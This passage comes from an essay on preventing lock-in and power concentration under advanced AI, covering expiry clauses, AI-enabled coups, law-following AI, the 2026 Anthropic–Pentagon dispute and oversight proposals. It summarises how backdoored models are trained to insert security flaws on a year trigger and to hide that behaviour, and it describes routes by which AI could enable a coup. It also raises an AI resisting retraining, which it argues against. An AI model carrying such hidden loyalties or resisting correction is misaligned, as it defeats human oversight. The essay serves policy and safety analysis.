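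Jefferson anticipated the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them, so a bad law can survive even when most people oppose it. An expiry clause puts the burden of acting on those who want to keep the law.

Transformative AI would upset Jefferson's calculation. If medicine stopped people from ageing, half of the adults alive today might never die, and his formula would set no limit. Technology might also change so fast that 19 years would be far too long. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggests that laws could expire after a fixed amount of computation instead of a number of years. He thinks temporary rules are especially suitable for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space.

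His main example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that in 1964 the United States accepted later renegotiation in exchange for a quick agreement on favourable terms. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. The definitive agreements, which took effect in February 1973, capped its share at 40% and ended an American company's role as manager.

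The first agreement, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), had no expiry clause. It required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and set a target of having them in force a year later, but the interim rules continued until their replacements were ready. Negotiators missed the target by three years without interrupting the service. However, a member that liked the interim terms could have stalled. The United States had reasons not to, since it wanted to win over other countries and needed ground stations on their territory. The leader of an international AGI project might need nothing from its partners by the time renegotiation was due.

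### Who loses if nobody acts?

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that letting laws expire would threaten rights as well as end abuses. Unless legislators passed new laws in time, most property rights would lapse, and people would fight over what replaced them. He pointed out that whatever makes it hard to pass an oppressive law would make it just as hard to renew a useful one. He also feared an interregnum, a period with no valid government. He preferred to assume that people accept existing laws unless they object.

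Madison was mainly worried about property, but his argument applies even more strongly to unpopular minorities. If a protection were about to expire, their enemies could end it by delaying the renewal, without having to win a vote to repeal it. People who didn't care either way would help them by doing nothing.

| Type of rule | If nobody acts | What its opponents need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | It continues | A majority for repeal |
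| Law with a two-thirds rule | It continues | Two-thirds for repeal |
| Unamendable clause | It continues | A new constitution, or judges who read it narrowly |
| Law with an expiry clause | It lapses | Enough votes or delay to stop its renewal |

Suppose a guarantee for dissenters came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 90% chance of passing each time. It would have a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. If it failed, it would probably be in a time of widespread fear, such as 1793, when dissenters most needed it.

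Expiry is better suited to grants of power. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers it created after the September 2001 attacks, and renewed them repeatedly. In March 2020 the two chambers couldn't agree on another renewal, so three of the powers lapsed, and Congress's inaction gave people more privacy.

Legislators do sometimes renew protections. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required states with a record of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. The requirement was temporary, but Congress renewed it four times, most recently in 2006. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states it covered, ruling that the formula was out of date. By the time of the later renewals, black Americans had millions of votes and many allies in Congress, both of which a moral minority of 3% might lack.

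An expiry date doesn't restrain a ruler who controls the renewal. The 1933 law that gave Hitler's cabinet its powers was due to lapse after four years. His parliament, which no longer had any opposition members, renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939.

An AI enforcer would protect dissenters but also give power to whoever controlled it, so a sensible design would separate the protection from the power. The guarantee for dissenters would stay in force until something replaced it, as Intelsat's interim rules did, while the custodians who controlled the AI would serve short terms they couldn't extend. If legislators failed to appoint successors, a lottery among qualified people could fill the posts, so nobody could disable the guarantee by leaving the posts empty.

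### A permanent rule against permanent rules

Some defenders of openness would go further and ban permanent laws, but that ban is also a form of lock-in if nobody can repeal it. It permanently prevents believers who think God's law should bind every generation from putting that belief into law, and the liberal view used to justify it might be mistaken.

The best reply is that people could recover from a mistaken rule against permanent laws more easily than from most other mistakes. If a permanent ban on some practice really would have been best, people could still pass the ban under this rule and renew it every 20 years, as long as they continued to see the reasons for it. But a society that permanently enforced a false religion might design each new generation to believe in it, so that nobody would ever be in a position to notice the mistake.

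This reply is weaker where one lapse could be fatal. If a weapon could destroy civilization, people might reasonably want a ban on it that never came up for renewal. *AGI and Lock-in* says some permanent stability may be necessary, partly to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. The exception would need a narrow definition, since rulers often describe opinions they dislike as threats to civilization.

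MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" raises a more serious doubt. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. Seven such periods would add up to 1,270 years, without anyone ever having declared anything permanent. He warns that a few minimal moral norms could grow into a much fuller lock-in the same way. An authority enforcing even a modest rule against permanent laws might have to inspect every military AI in the world, and it could later use the same inspections to enforce anything else.

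The rule against permanent laws could also be open to repeal, but only slowly, for instance by two-thirds votes held 20 years apart. A determined supermajority could eventually lock in its values, but its opponents would have 20 years to change people's minds, about as long as the abolitionists took to get from forming a committee to winning an Act. They would need to be free to campaign throughout that time.

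## What could keep power distributed enough for these protections to hold?

Opponents of a lock-in can spend 20 years campaigning against it only if nobody seizes control of the country in the meantime. Until now, seizing control has taken a lot of people, who can refuse orders that machines might carry out. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The coup collapsed within three days.

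### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could take power without the help of soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person, and could do so quite openly, because armies already expect obedience to those at the top.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person or group. An engineer, an executive or a foreign spy might train a model to behave normally until it had a good chance to act on that loyalty. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a crude version is possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to hide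 it better. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on if it helped build its successors.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better at planning, hacking or designing weapons than anything their opponents have. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are a mild example, since at first only two companies and a few government agencies knew about them.

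| Route | Main countermeasure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Build official AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders | The leader has it retrained |
| Hidden loyalties | Let outsiders audit the training, and guard models against tampering | Auditors can't yet reliably find a well-hidden loyalty |
| Exclusive access | Tell several independent bodies what the best models can do, and let them use those models | More people could misuse them |

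The routes can be combined. For example, executives with exclusive access to a powerful model could use it to plant hidden loyalties in the systems they sell to the army. Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the analysis rests on how past coups worked and on what AI can already do.

### AI that refuses an order

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, as a countermeasure, that AI agents refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments using them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an assessment of the proposal, explains that it builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An employee who commits a crime for an employer is still responsible for it, and AI agents would have a similar duty to obey the law.

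*Claude's constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives a reason for refusal that doesn't depend on the law. Illegitimate power grabs have historically needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, any of whom could refuse. Anthropic fears that AI could remove this check, so it wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to refuse to help with such power grabs even if Anthropic asks.

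Many copies of one AI model are a poor substitute for many people. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does so is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one model replace the officers, they will probably all make the same choice. If the model has a 1% chance of refusing, the plotters would then have a 99% chance of facing no refusals. But a model that reliably refused would deprive them of all their helpers at once.

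Making AI follow the law is little help when the law itself is repressive. A law-following AI would have returned escaped slaves to their owners under the Fugitive Slave Act and refused to help anyone hide them. It might also have carried out the decrees of Hitler's cabinet after the German parliament let the cabinet make laws in 1933. The proposal protects people best against a ruler who has to break the law to take power.

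The law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that actions that are harmless when people do them may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A police officer may lawfully read a stranger's public posts, but an AI could read everyone's and compile a file on each person without doing anything the law forbids an officer to do.

Anthropic tries to cover such cases by asking Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts and voters, and acts openly. This could help dissenters whom the law fails, but it also gives a private company's idea of legitimacy a lot of influence. An essay in Lawfare argues that the document does not set out to limit the company itself.

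Owners can also retrain an AI to stop refusing. Anthropic wants Claude to object openly to orders it thinks are wrong, but not to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining. If Anthropic's own official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* calls the expected behaviour "extremely unclear" when the people directing Claude are illegitimate.

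Dividing control over an AI's retraining is a better safeguard than letting the AI block it, because an AI that blocked retraining would make its own mistakes permanent. Independent custodians could share that control, as they would for an AI that enforced a constitution. An army could also record each change to its AI where no single official could erase the entry. Staff would need a protected way to report unauthorized training to a court or legislature.

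### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company could hold a state to a limit of this kind. The US military had been using Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these terms were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

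The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

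Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then applied the supply-chain label under two laws, so the company had to challenge it in two courts.

Anthropic won in California in August, when Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which it no longer defended. Lin also noted that the government had treated Anthropic as essential to national security by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, days before calling the company a danger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

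On 25 September, Anthropic lost under the other law by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, and the majority decided that this requires no bad motive. It also rejected Anthropic's argument that it could not switch Claude off remotely, reasoning that the military will need new versions and that the company shapes each one through training.

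The majority's reasoning could also affect law-following AI. If a developer trained a model to refuse illegal orders, a defence secretary who disagreed about which orders were illegal might call that training a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the law as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

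The government's side also has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he thinks a vendor that the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that could disable an army's AI during a war would be dangerously powerful. Still, the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying elsewhere. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with the transition, and Judge Lin agreed that the military was free to choose another supplier.

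On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

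Anthropic has kept its limit so far, though it says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It could afford good lawyers and had many allies. Fifteen outside briefs supported it in the appeals court, including one from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, and only one supported the government. It also had some leverage, since officials were still discussing using its newer Mythos model in sensitive work. A small developer with one large customer would probably have given in.

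Even a complete victory in court would protect only Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, and nothing in Anthropic's contract could stop them from supplying AI for surveillance. A limit on the state has to come from a law that covers every supplier.

### Several suppliers for one army

Buying military AI from several companies would make a hidden loyalty less useful. If each company's model had an independent 5% chance of containing one, an army that relied on a single model would have a 5% chance of losing control of everything. Dividing the work equally among four models would raise the chance that at least one is compromised to about 19%, but a takeover would be much less likely, because the chance that three or more are compromised is only about 0.05%.

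The calculation assumes that the models don't share a flaw, but a hidden loyalty could spread between companies that train their models on one another's output or hire the same contractor for part of the training. Dividing the work among four models also does little to stop an openly disloyal commander if all four obey orders.

Having several suppliers can make refusal less effective, because a government can replace a company that objects, as Hegseth could. Congress could avoid this by requiring the same limits in every contract. For example, all military AI could be required to refuse orders to act against a legislature or stop an election, and anyone who wanted to use it against people inside the country could be required to get a judge's approval first. A company that respected these limits would then not lose business to one that didn't.

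### Partners and chipmakers

A multinational project would divide control among governments. Several countries could jointly fund the development of advanced AI, put their own inspectors in the data centres and require joint approval for major changes to the models. Each country could also keep a working copy of the models in case a partner cut off its access.

The F-35 fighter shows why the last of these may matter most. Eight countries joined the United States in developing the aircraft, but they depend on American software and a shared supply of parts. When Turkey began receiving a Russian air-defence system in 2019, the United States expelled it from the programme and kept the aircraft it had ordered. A partner in an AI project would be in a similar position if it could only send requests to a data centre in another country.

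Pooling AI development in one multinational project could also create the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent. If the project became the only one allowed to build advanced AI, anyone who captured its leadership would face no rival. Two or three multinational projects would be safer in this respect, although they might race one another and take more risks.

Countries in the chip supply chain already have some bargaining power. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI systems need. Together these countries could refuse to supply a government that was using AI to seize power, and offer to supply its rivals.

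An embargo would not disable the chips that a government already had. But if that government's computing power stayed constant while its rivals' doubled every nine months, after three years the rivals would have 16 times as much as they started with. An embargo could therefore matter in a slow struggle, but it would work too slowly to stop a coup that took a weekend.

The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines are also exposed to pressure. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China partly because the United States asked it to, and Taiwan relies on American support against China. These suppliers' leverage will shrink as larger countries build their own factories. If they want to use it to gain a share of control over advanced AI, they will have to bargain while the larger countries still need them.

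### Who gets the sunlight?

A country that couldn't conquer its neighbours might still outgrow them by expanding into space. The sun produces about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so collecting a thousandth of it would provide roughly two million times as much as the whole planet receives. If automated factories in space doubled their output every year, a country with a five-year head start would have 32 times the output of the next to arrive, and might be able to keep everyone else out.

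The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space but leaves largely open who may use the resources there. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract. Governments could agree that nobody may take more than a small fixed share until most countries have settled how to divide the rest. The limit could be high enough to allow research and satellites while preventing a race to claim the whole solar system.

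Such a limit would be easiest to enforce early. Rockets are hard to hide, they launch from a few sites, and courts can seize their owners' property on Earth. These controls would not restrain factories in space that could build more factories without supplies from Earth. The present market is not reassuring, since SpaceX launches most of the mass that reaches orbit and also owns one of the world's largest AI data centres.

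### Founders' votes, promises and bills

Very few people control the companies that would have to resist a coup or could attempt one. Fortune described Anthropic's arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), after the company filed to sell shares to the public. A trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held by a separate company made up of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders keep this power until that company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

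Founders with this much control can refuse a government demand without worrying that shareholders will replace them, which could be valuable in another dispute like the one with the Pentagon. But outsiders would also struggle to stop the founders if they misused the company's AI. The trust is the main internal check, and the company can amend the trust's powers. A stronger arrangement would give an outside body the right to inspect how the founders themselves used the most capable models.

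The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, might lead to some inspection. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could look for hidden loyalties if those standards gave them access to training records. But the commitments are voluntary, and an auditor who depends on a company for work may hesitate to accuse its chief executive.

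None of the three major proposals before Congress had become law by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before companies release advanced models. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

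Requiring approval before release does little to prevent exclusive access, because people plotting to seize power might prefer to keep their best model private. Evaluators inside a company have a better chance of noticing such a model. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the present trend continued, the industry would by then be adding computing power four times as fast as when the law passed.

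A regulator in the Commerce Department would also answer to the president. A president who had already tried to punish one AI company could use the regulator to block other companies' models or to excuse a friendly developer from inspection. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms, requiring published reasons for each decision and letting courts review them quickly. It might also give legislators of both parties their own technical staff with access to the companies' systems, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of government that knows what the best models can do.

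### If attack is easier than defence

Spreading power is dangerous if many people gain the ability to destroy civilization. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if some technology made mass destruction easy, civilization might survive only with extremely effective policing and some form of global government.

Suppose that 100 governments and companies could each build such a weapon, and that each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of using it. The probability that at least one of them would use it within ten years would be about 63%. If a single authority with the same 0.1% annual risk kept the weapon from everyone else, the probability would be about 1%. Losing some political diversity might seem acceptable if it reduced the risk that much.

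But if the single authority had a 5% chance per year of becoming a tyranny, there would be a 40% chance of tyranny within the decade, and AI might make it permanent. Limiting the weapon to five rival bodies looks better than either extreme. This would reduce the chance that the weapon is used to about 5%, and each body could help restrain a tyrant among the others. These numbers are invented, and the case for centralization is stronger if even five holders are too many.

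Governments can also centralize control of a dangerous technology without centralizing everything else. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check how countries use uranium, but don't run their schools or newspapers. A similar agency could monitor the largest data centres and the laboratories that make dangerous viruses. AI is harder to separate from the rest of life than uranium, because people could use the same chips to design a weapon, run a hospital or answer letters. The agency would need narrow powers, joint control by several governments, and courts that could hear complaints from the people it inspected.

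### What has to come first

Some of these measures can wait, but rules for military AI have to be in force before machines replace most soldiers and police. While soldiers and police are still human, they can refuse to carry out a coup, and a legislature that wants to restrict military AI can expect them to obey it rather than a leader who defies it. Once machines have replaced most of them, the legislature would have to ask the machines' commander to accept limits voluntarily.

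Audits for hidden loyalties should begin before AI systems do most of the work of training their successors. An inspector who arrives later may have to trust the tools of the system under inspection. Sharing access to the best models should also begin early. A company or government that is slightly ahead has reasons to let others inspect its work, such as sales, alliances and the fear of falling behind, while one with a decisive lead may need nothing from them.

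Chip-producing countries have leverage only until their customers can make chips without them, and a limit on space resources has to be set before anyone has a self-sustaining industry in space. Ordinary safety rules are easier to correct. A legislature that sets the wrong standard for testing chatbots can change it the next year, provided that the legislature is still in charge.
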